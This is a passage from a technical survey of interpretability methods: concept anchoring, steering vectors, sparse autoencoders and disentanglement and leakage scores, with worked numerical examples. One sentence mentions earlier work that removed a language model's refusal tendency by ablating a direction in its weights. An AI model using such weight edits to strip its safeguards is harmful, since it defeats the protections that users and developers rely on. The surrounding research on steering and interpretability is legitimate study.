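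| Semi-supervised bottleneck (Tiwari and colleagues) | All categories for 1–15% of images | The whole decision of the logic program | Blocks of coordinates for categories | Object-based autoencoder, 70,000 rendered scenes |
| Bottleneck with unnamed content | All named concepts for all training images | Part of the decision | Extra units or vectors beside the scores | ResNet-18, 200 bird species |
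| Bottleneck with discovered concepts | None, but someone must interpret the concepts | The whole decision, if the interpretations are right | Concept layer added to a trained network | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
| Concept whitening | A set of examples for each concept | The part that uses the aligned axes | Replaces a normalization layer | DenseNet161, 365 kinds of scene |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples for red | The part that uses the anchored direction | Latent vector scaled to length 1, extra loss terms | Autoencoder with five latent coordinates, colours only |

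## Comparison with directions found after training

The colour autoencoder used about 83 "red" labels during training. A researcher could instead train the network without labels and use the same 83 afterwards to find where the network represents red. Neither approach has an advantage in the number of labels needed, since Fraser and Wielopolski note that a concept activation vector may need as few as 30 examples. The comparison therefore depends on how well the resulting directions work.

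### Two directions from the same labels

A concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary of the linear classifier that produces it and points toward the examples with the concept. A difference-of-means direction, which is simpler to compute, is the average latent vector of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it.

The difference of means and the direction of a linear classifier can differ even when they come from the same examples. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and a dark photograph without stripes lies at (0, 1). Stripes add (2, 0) to a photograph's vector, and bright light adds (2, 2). With one photograph of each combination, the striped photographs average (3, 2) and the plain ones average (1, 2), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (0.71,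 −0.71).

| Photograph | Latent vector | Value along difference of means | Value along classifier direction | After removing difference of means | After removing classifier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.71 | (0, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Striped, dark | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Plain, bright | (2, 3) | 2 | −0.71 | (0, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Plain, dark | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

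The classifier direction is better for recognizing stripes because it is unaffected by brightness, whereas a dark striped photograph and a bright plain one both have the value 2 along the difference of means. But the difference of means is better for removing stripes, since removing it gives striped and plain photographs identical vectors. Removing the classifier direction leaves the striped photographs with larger values on average, a difference that later layers could still use.

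A trained network may therefore have no single direction that is best for every purpose. Anchoring does not automatically solve this, because the designer uses the same vector v both to measure a concept and to remove it.

The direction found also depends on which examples are labelled. If the only labelled photographs were a bright striped one and a dark plain one, their difference would be (4, 2), which is 27 degrees away from the effect of stripes. Using pairs that differ only in the concept avoids this error.

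### How reliably fitted directions steer language models

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used such pairs to test difference-of-means directions in two language models. Each pair consisted of one question with two possible answers, A and B, only one of which showed a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy. They recorded the model's activations at the answer letter and computed

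v = average of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)],

where x is the question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and y₋ is the other answer. To steer the model on a new question, they added λv to its activations at the last token, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5. They then measured how much higher the model scored the letter for y₊ than the letter for y₋. The slope of this difference against λ is the steerability. If the difference rises from −1 to 2 over the full range of λ, for example, the steerability is 1.

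Tan and colleagues tested 40 data sets, most of which provided about 400 pairs for computing the vector. Steerability varied widely between inputs in every data set. In several, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half the inputs. Some behaviours were barely steerable, perhaps because the data were poor or the model had no single direction for the behaviour.

Part of the variation depended on the format of the question. In some data sets, steering worked better when the intended answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though each letter had been the intended answer equally often in the pairs.

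The vectors also worked fairly well, though less well on average, when the prompt contained new instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred best between prompts on which the model behaved similarly without steering. This is a practical problem because developers often want to steer a model toward behaviour it does not normally show.

An average can hide large differences between inputs. If stripes added (2, 0) to bright photographs but (−1, 0) to dark ones, the average difference would be (0.5, 0). Adding this vector to a dark photograph would move it in the opposite direction from adding stripes.

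Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this kind of disagreement predicts unreliable steering. The thesis covers 36 data sets and one of the models that Tan and colleagues used, Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs had a high cosine similarity to their average, and also when the examples with and without the behaviour lay further apart along the steering direction. A developer can check both before using a vector.

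Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one fairly old model and do not prove it.

None of this shows that anchored directions would steer more reliably than directions found after training. Anchoring might help if an ordinary model has no single direction for a behaviour, because training could create one. But if later layers respond to the same direction differently in different contexts, steering with an anchored direction could be just as uneven. Experiments with the colour autoencoder cannot settle this because its inputs have no context.

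### Finding many features without labels

Sparse autoencoders look for many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the latent vectors of a finished model from a small number of active features. For a latent vector z, it computes

a = σ(E(z − b)) and z′ = Da + b,

where E and D are weight matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ sets many of the values to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the original latent space, and the corresponding entry of a is the strength of that feature. A common training loss is

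‖z − z′‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|,

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Training a sparse autoencoder needs no concept labels, but the designer cannot specify which features will appear. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A naming tool then gave each feature the best-fitting name from a list, and they used the score for that fit as the measure of the feature's interpretability.

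They measured steerability with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through the same encoder. They gave it a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the feature's name. The feature named "dishwasher" produced "Dishwasher", but the one named "rubble" produced "Shadow".

A feature that fits its name well is only slightly more likely to control the output. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49 per cent also had above-average steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Overall, 18.8 per cent of the features scored above average on both measures, close to the 17 per cent expected if the two scores were unrelated.

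The features also missed many concepts. They covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words. They missed 27 and 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, the photo dataset on which Kulkarni and colleagues had trained the sparse autoencoder.

### Fixing some of the features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. For example, suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) turns them into the activations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A decoder that inverts the encoder's matrix reconstructs both concepts perfectly, even though each feature responds to both concepts.

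Allowing only one active feature per input rules out this solution, but training can then get stuck. In one of their examples, the first feature responds to both concepts, the second responds to neither, and the decoder always outputs (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is zero, so training stops there even though a perfect solution exists.

Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties the first k features to known directions wᵢ. For a sparse autoencoder, it adds the loss

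λ Σ (‖eᵢ − wᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ − wᵢ‖²) over i = 1, …, k,

where eᵢ is the encoder's row and dᵢ the decoder's column for feature i. If the directions are unknown, the designer averages the latent vectors of each labelled class and scales each average to length 1.

Unlike Sparse Concept Anchoring, which has a similar name, this method leaves the latent vectors of an already trained model unchanged. The designer chooses which feature will represent a class, but the class's direction comes from the model.

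Tang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to some learned feature exceeded 0.95, and scored only directions that had not served as anchors. In three types of sparse autoencoder that keep only the strongest features, anchors raised recovery from 84–85 to 87–89 per cent. A simpler type recovered none with or without anchors. Fixing some features can help training recover others, but the improvement was modest.

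With 30 anchors and CLIP representations of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, recovery rose from 0 to about 24 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because class averages served as both the anchors and the correct answers. The 30 anchors alone could account for 3 percentage points of this. The rest may be a real improvement, but the averages also include whatever all the images share, so one class's anchor may closely match another class's average.

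### Adding named concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues supply missing concepts by adding new units to a sparse autoencoder. They keep the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores for interpretability and steerability, discard the rest, and add a unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover. Training leaves the retained features unchanged and gives the new units three goals:

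- The whole system should reconstruct the original latent vectors, making up for the discarded features.
- Each new unit should match CLIP's estimate of how strongly an image shows the concept.
- When the reconstructed vector goes back through the concept encoder, the same concepts should come out.

The second goal uses CLIP's estimates as labels, so the user only has to supply a list of words. The third trains the decoder so that changing a concept unit has the intended effect.

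Across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator, Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steerability. The steerability figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. For one version of LLaVA, they give an average steerability gain of 14.0 per cent, but the two scores in their table rose by only about 7 per cent each. Correcting this lowers the overall steerability gain to about 12 per cent, with a range from about 2 per cent for the image generator to 27.5 per cent for the other version of LLaVA.

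Separate scores for that version of LLaVA help explain the improvement. The steerability scores below were measured with all other features set to zero.

| Group of units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete system | 0.244 | 0.261 |

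The retained features alone had slightly higher steerability than the complete system, so the average rose because the weak features had been removed. Part of this rise is a selection effect, since the retained features were selected using the same kinds of score. The new units were the easiest to interpret and steered better than the average original feature, but not as well as the retained ones. Their main benefit is that they represent concepts the user asked for.

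### Aligning features in image generators

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) connects features to concepts in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, without labels, on the activations of an already trained diffusion model. For each concept, it then uses 1,000 images to learn a linear map from the autoencoder's features to a change in the activations. The training loss is lower when this change makes an image better fit a text description such as "smiling". The features with the largest weights in the map become the concept's features.

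To test a feature, they changed it and measured the effect with classifiers for facial attributes. Their editing precision ratio is the average change in the target attribute's score divided by the average change in the other attributes' scores. They also trained classifiers to recognize each concept from its top feature alone or from its top 16, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

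| Concept | Precision ratio, CASL | Precision ratio, best other method | Accuracy, 1 feature | Accuracy, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67% | 99% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 68% | 82% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 66% | 86% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 76% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 68% | 94% |

CASL had the highest ratio for every concept, but each ratio comes from only 32 images, and the results varied widely. Its largest lead, about 1.1 for smiling, is only around half the reported spread. For big noses, the target attribute changed barely more than the others.

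The classifiers also recognized concepts better when they used more features, which shows that no single feature contains all the information about a concept. But when He and colleagues changed several features at once to add a smile, the edits became less precise. Anchoring is meant to avoid this tradeoff by training the network to concentrate a concept in one place.

### Existing models and new concepts

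The main advantage of finding directions after training is that it works on existing models. Training a sparse autoencoder took He and colleagues about six hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the map for each concept took a few minutes. With Sparse Concept Anchoring, the network has to be trained again to add a concept. The designer needs access to the training process and has to know in advance which concepts will matter.

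Permanent removal is also possible with a direction found after training, because changing the next layer's weights from W to W − Wvvᵀ works for any unit vector v. Fraser and Wielopolski cite earlier work that used a similar change to remove a language model's tendency to refuse requests, with negligible loss of performance.

Training with repulsion terms can move other content, such as cyan, off red's axis, which fitting a direction after training cannot do. This may be the most important advantage of anchoring.

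### The missing comparison

Fraser and Wielopolski report no direct comparison between anchoring and fitting a direction to an unanchored model, so their results do not show how much better anchoring is than using the same labels after training.

A fair experiment would train two five-coordinate colour autoencoders from each of 60 random seeds. Both would have the same architecture, normalization and separation term, but only one would have the anchor and repulsion terms. The experimenter would save every colour labelled "red" during the anchored run, including repeats, and use that list to fit a direction in the other network.

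The closest equivalent to the anchor is the average of the labelled latent vectors, scaled to length 1, because the summed anchor loss is lowest in that direction. A difference of means and a linear classifier are also worth trying, with randomly chosen unlabelled colours as the examples without the concept.

Next, the experimenter would rotate the unanchored latent space to put the fitted direction on the first axis. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the same suppression and weight ablation would work on both networks. The comparison should cover the errors on all 17 colours and average them over all seeds instead of selecting the best run. The unanchored networks should also receive as much tuning as the anchored ones.

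Finding the direction for red would be easy in such a small space. With the spread assumed in the earlier calculation of labelling error, 83 examples in five dimensions are enough to estimate a direction to within about 1.4 degrees. Any large advantage for anchoring would therefore have to come from a better arrangement of the colours. Training a third set of networks with the anchor but no repulsion terms would show whether the anchor or the repulsion terms produce that advantage.

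A fourth set of networks could start training without an anchor, then continue with the anchor and repulsion terms applied to the fitted direction. If removal were equally selective in these networks, developers could add anchors to existing models by further training. If it were less selective, that would support the argument that a network's structure becomes harder to change after early training.

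The experiment would also need wider networks. The same calculation gives an error of about 14 degrees for a direction fitted with 83 examples in 512 dimensions. Anchoring could have a larger advantage there if it pulls the concept's examples together, but the labels might be too few to anchor the concept accurately.

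## Testing whether a direction carries its concept and nothing else

An experimenter comparing an anchored direction with a fitted one needs tests that either direction could fail. The statement that a direction carries its concept and nothing else combines several claims that each need their own test.

| Claim | Test on examples kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Presence: the direction carries the concept | Do examples of the concept score higher along the direction than other examples? |
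| Exclusivity: the direction carries nothing else | Can a classifier predict other concepts from the score? |
| Completeness: nothing else carries the concept | Can a classifier still predict the concept from the rest of the latent vector? |
| Causal effect: the network uses the direction for the concept | Does changing the score change the output as intended, and only in that way? |

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory for presence and exclusivity. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it retains all the information about that variable, and minimal if it contains only that information. A coordinate for red could be both sufficient and minimal and still fail the completeness test, because the network might also encode red elsewhere.

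### Presence

An example's score is its dot product with the target direction, ẑ · v. The usual measure of whether the direction carries its concept is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Chen and colleagues used to test the axes of concept whitening. The ROC curve plots the share of the concept's examples that score above a threshold against the share of other examples that do, as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the share of pairs, each with one example of the concept and one other example, in which the concept's example scores higher, with ties counting half.

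Suppose three reds score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other colours score 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a red with another colour, and the red scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5.

The AUC suits rare concepts because it doesn't depend on how common they are, but it reflects only the order of the scores. If every red scored 0.02 and every other colour 0.01, the AUC would be 1, although the reds would be almost at right angles to their target. An anchoring experiment should therefore also report the average cosine similarity to the target. The choice of comparison examples also affects the AUC, since red is easier to tell from cyan than from orange.

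Networks with nearly the same concept AUC can differ greatly in how accurately they classify. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bottleneck models that had only 22 named concepts for the bird photographs. The first computed the species from those concepts alone, and the second also used 500 unnamed units. Their average concept AUCs were 93.9 and 93.7 per cent, but the first identified 47.6 per cent of the birds and the second 73.3 per cent.

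### Exclusivity and completeness

To test whether a direction carries only its own concept, an experimenter trains a small classifier to predict another concept from the score along that direction alone. The right benchmark is how well the true value of the direction's own concept predicts the other concept. In the four-coordinate colour autoencoder, cyan lay at the far end of red's axis, so the score would identify cyan almost perfectly, while knowing only that a colour isn't red would barely help. The classifier has to be flexible enough to pick out a band of scores, because the other concept may lie in the middle of the range. The test can only reveal concepts that have labels.

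To test completeness, the experimenter removes the component along v and trains a classifier to detect the concept in the remainder. Because the representations are normalized, the remainder's length reveals the size of the removed component. Pure red, for example, leaves a remainder of almost zero length, and a flexible classifier could recognize red from that length alone. The experimenter should therefore rescale the remainder to length 1, which gives the same vector that the decoder receives after weight ablation.

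The classifier also needs all the remaining coordinates as input at once. Suppose red shifts each of 100 independent coordinates by 0.3 standard deviations. Any one of them predicts red with an AUC of only 0.58, but the best combination of all 100 has an AUC of 0.98.

### Three disentanglement scores

Several scores from disentanglement research compare coordinates with known factors of variation. Each reduces exclusivity or completeness to one number, usually averaged over many factors.

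*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap. For a factor v, it takes the two coordinates that provide the most information about v and computes

(I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)) / H(v),

where z₁ is the best coordinate, z₂ is the second best, and H(v) is the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify its value. A yes-or-no concept that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best coordinate provides 0.7 bits about it and the second best provides 0.2, the gap is (0.7 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.5. If both provided 0.7 bits, the gap would be 0, because the concept would have no single home.

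The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) uses prediction errors instead of bits. Locatello and colleagues describe it as the difference in error between the two coordinates that best predict a factor, averaged over the factors. If the best coordinate predicts redness with a 5 per cent error and the next best with a 30 per cent error, the difference for redness is 0.25.

DCI disentanglement starts from the coordinate instead of the factor. A researcher trains models to predict each of K factors from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. Dividing one coordinate's importances by their sum gives shares p₁, …, p_K, and its score is

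1 − H(p) / log K, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A coordinate scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages the coordinates' scores, weighted by their importance. With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.53. Adding eight factors for which it has no importance raises its score to 0.86, although the coordinate is the same. Scores from different lists of factors are therefore not comparable.

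The following cases, with two independent yes-or-no concepts, show how differently the scores can behave.

| Where the information is | Gap for red | DCI disentanglement of red's coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate holds only red, and no other coordinate holds red | 1 | 1 |
| Two coordinates each hold a full copy of red | 0 | 1 |
| One coordinate holds all of both red and "dark" | 1 | 0 |

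The mutual information gap and the SAP score detect a second copy of the concept but miss a second concept in the same coordinate. DCI disentanglement does the reverse. Both gap scores evaluate coordinates one at a time, so they would miss a concept such as red if it were spread thinly over 100 coordinates. None of the three scores uses the network's output.

Averaging over every factor would also unfairly penalize an anchored network, because its free coordinates have no assigned meaning. The designer can report red's gap and the DCI score of red's coordinate separately.

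With few labels, some scores are more dependable than others. Locatello and colleagues compared scores computed from 100 labelled images with scores from 10,000. The mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement generally agreed well across the two tests, but SAP agreed less well. SAP needs a classifier for each coordinate and factor, and one factor in a collection of car images had 183 possible values, more than the number of labelled images. With 1,000 labels, SAP's agreement improved considerably.

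### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed two scores that allow for correlated concepts. The first, the oracle impurity score, starts from a purity matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a small network that predicts the true value of concept j from the learned representation of concept i. A second matrix does the same with the true value of concept i in place of the learned representation. For k concepts, the score is

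(2/k) √(sum of the squared differences between the two matrices).

For two independent concepts, red and dark, the true labels give a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If the learned coordinates give (0.98, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.97), the differences are −0.02, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.03, and the score is 0.32. Almost all of the score comes from red's coordinate predicting "dark". The formula squares the differences, so a coordinate that predicts its own concept poorly also raises the score.

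The niche impurity score is closer to a completeness test. To compute it, one removes the coordinates whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, trains a network to predict the concept from the remaining coordinates, and averages the AUC over concepts and thresholds.

To check the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial representations of five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure one, each coordinate was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was true and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. In the impure one, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the slice to encode the other four concepts, so every coordinate determined all five.

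| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| DCI disentanglement | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The gap did not reveal the impurity because of how the gap was estimated. By definition, it should be 0 for the impure set, where any two coordinates provide full information about every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that estimates of mutual information are too sensitive to their settings. For instance, an estimate that sorts values into wide bins cannot detect the slices.

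The oracle impurity score also reflected only part of the hidden information. The true concepts were weakly correlated, with any two agreeing about 58 per cent of the time. If the small networks had made correct predictions from every slice, the score would have been about 75 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier was too weak.

Niche impurity is harder to interpret. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which still uses both scores, gives 0.5 as the value for no impurity, but the score for the true labels is a more useful reference point. The pure set scored 0.66, at least partly because correlated concepts help to predict one another.

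Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then applied the scores to trained networks. Bottlenecks with unbounded concept scores were generally less pure than those with scores between 0 and 1, and shrinking the concept predictor also increased impurity. Concept whitening was no purer by the oracle score than methods that use no concept labels, even though it had high AUCs and low similarity between concepts.

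### Newer measures of leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that the oracle score was relatively high even for independently trained bottlenecks with thresholded scores, which have no leakage by construction. Niche impurity was also very high for these models. The oracle score requires training a network for every pair of concepts, and its value varied so much between repetitions that it often could not distinguish models with different amounts of leakage.

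Parisini and colleagues propose two measures based on mutual information. Concepts-task leakage for a concept is

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the task label. If the label has 1 bit of entropy, the true concept provides 0.2 bits about it and the prediction provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. Interconcept leakage is a similar difference, between what two predicted concepts reveal about each other and what their true values reveal.

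Parisini and colleagues compared these measures with the damage done by correcting every concept score. They defined the damage as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives true concepts. Concepts-task leakage correlated with the damage more strongly than the oracle score did on all eight data sets. On the bird photographs, the correlation was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage and 0.44 for the oracle score. In their table, interconcept leakage has a slightly weaker correlation than the oracle score on three data sets, although they say that both new measures did better on every data set.

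In one comparison, two models trained on rendered shapes had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. Correcting the concepts did not reduce the first model's accuracy but lowered the second's by 67 percentage points. The second was trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept loss.

These measures need some adjustment for anchoring. The colour autoencoder has no task label, so the nearest equivalent measure is how much red's coordinate reveals about another property beyond what the true amount of red reveals. The true amount has to be graded, because with a yes-or-no label, orange's intermediate position on the axis would count as leakage.

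Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless, and even necessary when the named concepts are incomplete. The argument requires sufficiency, which means that the representation keeps the task information the named concepts lack. It also requires localization, which means that the part an intervention changes provides the same information about the task as the concept itself, given everything else. An anchored network is meant to meet both conditions.

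### Causal effect

A classifier can find information that the rest of the network ignores. For example, correcting the named concepts in Espinosa Zarlenga's bottleneck with 500 unnamed units did not improve its predictions after ordinary joint training. Corrections did improve them when training also included the task loss computed with the true concepts in place of the predicted ones.

The same loss worked on an ordinary network not trained to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned concepts to some of its units and inserted the concepts' true values during training. After training, inserting true values improved the network's predictions, although the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 80.8 per cent. A direction can therefore have a strong causal effect even when it predicts its concept only moderately well.

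Parisini and colleagues argue that if intervening with correct concept values makes a bottleneck's predictions worse, leakage must have occurred, but that improved predictions do not rule it out. In models that represent concepts with vectors, more leakage can even accompany better responses to these interventions.

Testing an anchored direction requires measuring how much the target property changes and how much everything else changes. Fraser and Wielopolski report both through the errors for individual colours, but all their interventions reduce red. They don't show whether increasing the first coordinate of a grey would make it redder by a predictable amount without changing its brightness.

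### Wolves and snow

Suppose a designer anchors "wolf" with photographs in which nearly all the wolves stand in snow and nearly all the dogs stand on grass. Training can reduce the anchor loss by using snow alone to move photographs toward the target. Suppose the resulting direction scores every photograph with snow 1 and every other photograph 0, while a second direction responds to the animal and scores 90 per cent of wolves and 10 per cent of dogs 1 on any background.

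| Test photographs | Wolves in snow | Dogs in snow | AUC, snow direction | AUC, animal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Balanced backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

On ordinary held-out photographs, a direction that detects snow passes the presence test for wolves and even scores higher than the direction that recognizes wolves. Only tests on photographs with changed backgrounds reveal that it detects snow instead of wolves.

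The exclusivity test would also miss the problem on the original mix. The snow direction predicts snow with an AUC of 1, but the true label "wolf" predicts snow with an AUC of 0.95, so the excess is only 0.05. With balanced backgrounds, the true label's AUC falls to 0.5 and the excess rises to 0.5. The experimenter therefore has to break the correlation in the test data by collecting wolves on grass and dogs in snow or by editing the backgrounds.

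In a related experiment with simple shapes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each class its own background colour in 75 per cent of the training images, then tested the bottleneck on the original images. It predicted the concepts accurately but the class poorly, even though the concepts completely determine the class. Both impurity scores were higher than for a bottleneck trained on the original images. The researchers infer that the concept scores had also carried the background colour. A model with this kind of shortcut passes a presence test even on changed backgrounds, so the experimenter has to check the output as well.

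Impurity scores can miss a network's use of features outside a concept's own region of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes networks that use such features, but their scores indicated no impurity because the scores compare predictions with labels, regardless of which features produced the predictions. A more direct test is to change the input outside the region and measure the effect on the concept's score. For the wolf, that means replacing the snow and keeping the animal.

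### Controls

A good result along v means little unless it is compared with results along other directions. Suppose red and the other colours have equal spread, and their means lie four standard deviations apart. The AUC along the line between the means is then 0.998. In five dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with that line, ignoring the sign, and gives an AUC of about 0.90. In 512 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.04 and the AUC is about 0.55. An AUC of 0.9 is therefore unimpressive in a very small latent space.

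Random directions also provide a control for interventions. Moving a latent vector can damage the output because the decoder has never received a vector like it, so the experimenter should also move it the same distance in random directions for comparison. In a wide layer, a concept direction can easily outperform this control, since a random direction probably affects nothing in particular. Directions fitted to shuffled labels, or to a different real concept, are a stricter control. Fraser and Wielopolski report no tests of random directions.

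The comparison proposed earlier, with an unanchored network and a probe fitted to the same labels, shows how much of the result would have occurred without anchoring. The experimenter should also test the unanchored network's first coordinate, because the Adam optimizer can favour the coordinate axes.

Each method needs several runs, and the report should give their full spread. If the variation is random and follows a bell curve, the best of 60 runs will exceed the average by about 2.3 standard deviations, so comparing the best anchored run with an average control would favour anchoring even if anchoring had no effect. Besides the starting weights, results can also depend on the choice of labelled examples and on the measurement itself. Locatello and colleagues drew five sets of labelled examples in each setting of their few-label study, and Parisini and colleagues repeated the leakage measurements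 on each model. *Measuring What Matters* gives leakage scores from only one seed, so the difference between two of its designs, which had concepts-task leakage of 0.098 and 0.108, may be due to chance.

Variation between seeds is also a useful baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most important inputs for each bird species in different models. The leaky model with the extra loss shared an average of 4.3 of them with a model that had no leakage, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss. Two non-leaky models with different seeds shared only 4.5, so 4.3 is about as high as could be expected.

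The test labels must play no part in training or in choosing between runs. Pure red, the main test colour in Fraser and Wielopolski's experiments, was also the colour most often labelled in training. This overlap probably matters little for such smooth data, but reds that fall between the training grid's points would make a cleaner test. Choosing the run on one set of colours and measuring its selectivity on another would also remove the bias from reporting the best of 60 runs.

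Testing a direction can take several times as many held-out labels as the 83 that anchored red. With 30 examples of the concept and many others for comparison, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 500 examples of the concept. The exclusivity test also requires labels for other concepts.

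## Fixing concept locations in language models

The colour autoencoder encodes each input as one latent vector. A transformer computes a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so a designer who wants to anchor "biology" must first decide which vectors the anchor term should act on. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the 2026 summary of the method, does not test it on a transformer. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest that a first attempt might apply a weak anchor term to every token in a labelled passage. They name models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a longer-term goal.

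### Which vectors to constrain

The anchor term would have to be weak because a token's vector represents many properties at once. If a vector of length 1 represents 25 independent properties equally strongly, its cosine similarity to each property's direction is 1/√25, or 0.2. The anchor loss for that token is then 0.8, and the pull is close to its maximum, although the vector may already represent biology well. Pulling the vector all the way to the target would erase everything else the model needs to predict the next word. A low weight limits this damage, and a designer could also stop the pull once the cosine similarity reaches a chosen value.

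The choice of layer matters too, because a concept's direction changes from one layer to the next. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows 17 concepts through the layers of 29 language models. For each concept and model, it compares the concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the model assembles the concept. In 15.4 per cent of the 493 cases, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

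An anchor at one layer therefore doesn't stop later layers from rotating the concept away from v. Anchoring the concept to v at every layer would oppose that rotation, which could hurt the model if the rotation is useful. The 29 models had no anchors, so they don't show whether a transformer needs the rotation or would learn just as well without it.

### Routes around the anchor

Suppose a designer anchors "Golden Gate Bridge" at layer 10 of a 20-layer transformer and suppresses it there. The model is given "The colour of the Golden Gate Bridge is" and must predict the next word.

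Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, may already have copied information from "Bridge" to the vector for "is" at layer 4. The model could then have computed there that the answer is probably "orange". That result depends on the bridge but need not lie along the bridge's direction, so suppressing the direction at layer 10 can leave it intact.

The concept can also reach later layers through the residual stream, because a second copy in other coordinates can pass through layer 10 unchanged. Later layers could also rebuild the concept from "Golden" and "Gate". Suppressing v at every layer would help only if the concept lay along v at every layer.

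*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists residual connections and attention as ways a transformer might bypass an anchor. The colour autoencoder has neither, and the paper leaves open whether anchoring can resist such bypasses.

### Directions that depend on context

Even without a bypass, one direction may have different effects in different sentences. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how a small change to a token's vector affects the probability of words associated with a concept. For a change in direction v, the effect is approximately

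σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

The matrix J converts a small change in the vector into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. The list r has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other word. In the standard deviations σ and the correlation, each word counts in proportion to its current probability.

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to v, and the second measures how far the context allows the concept to be expressed. The correlation, which Shafran and Geva call alignment, shows whether the response favours the concept's words.

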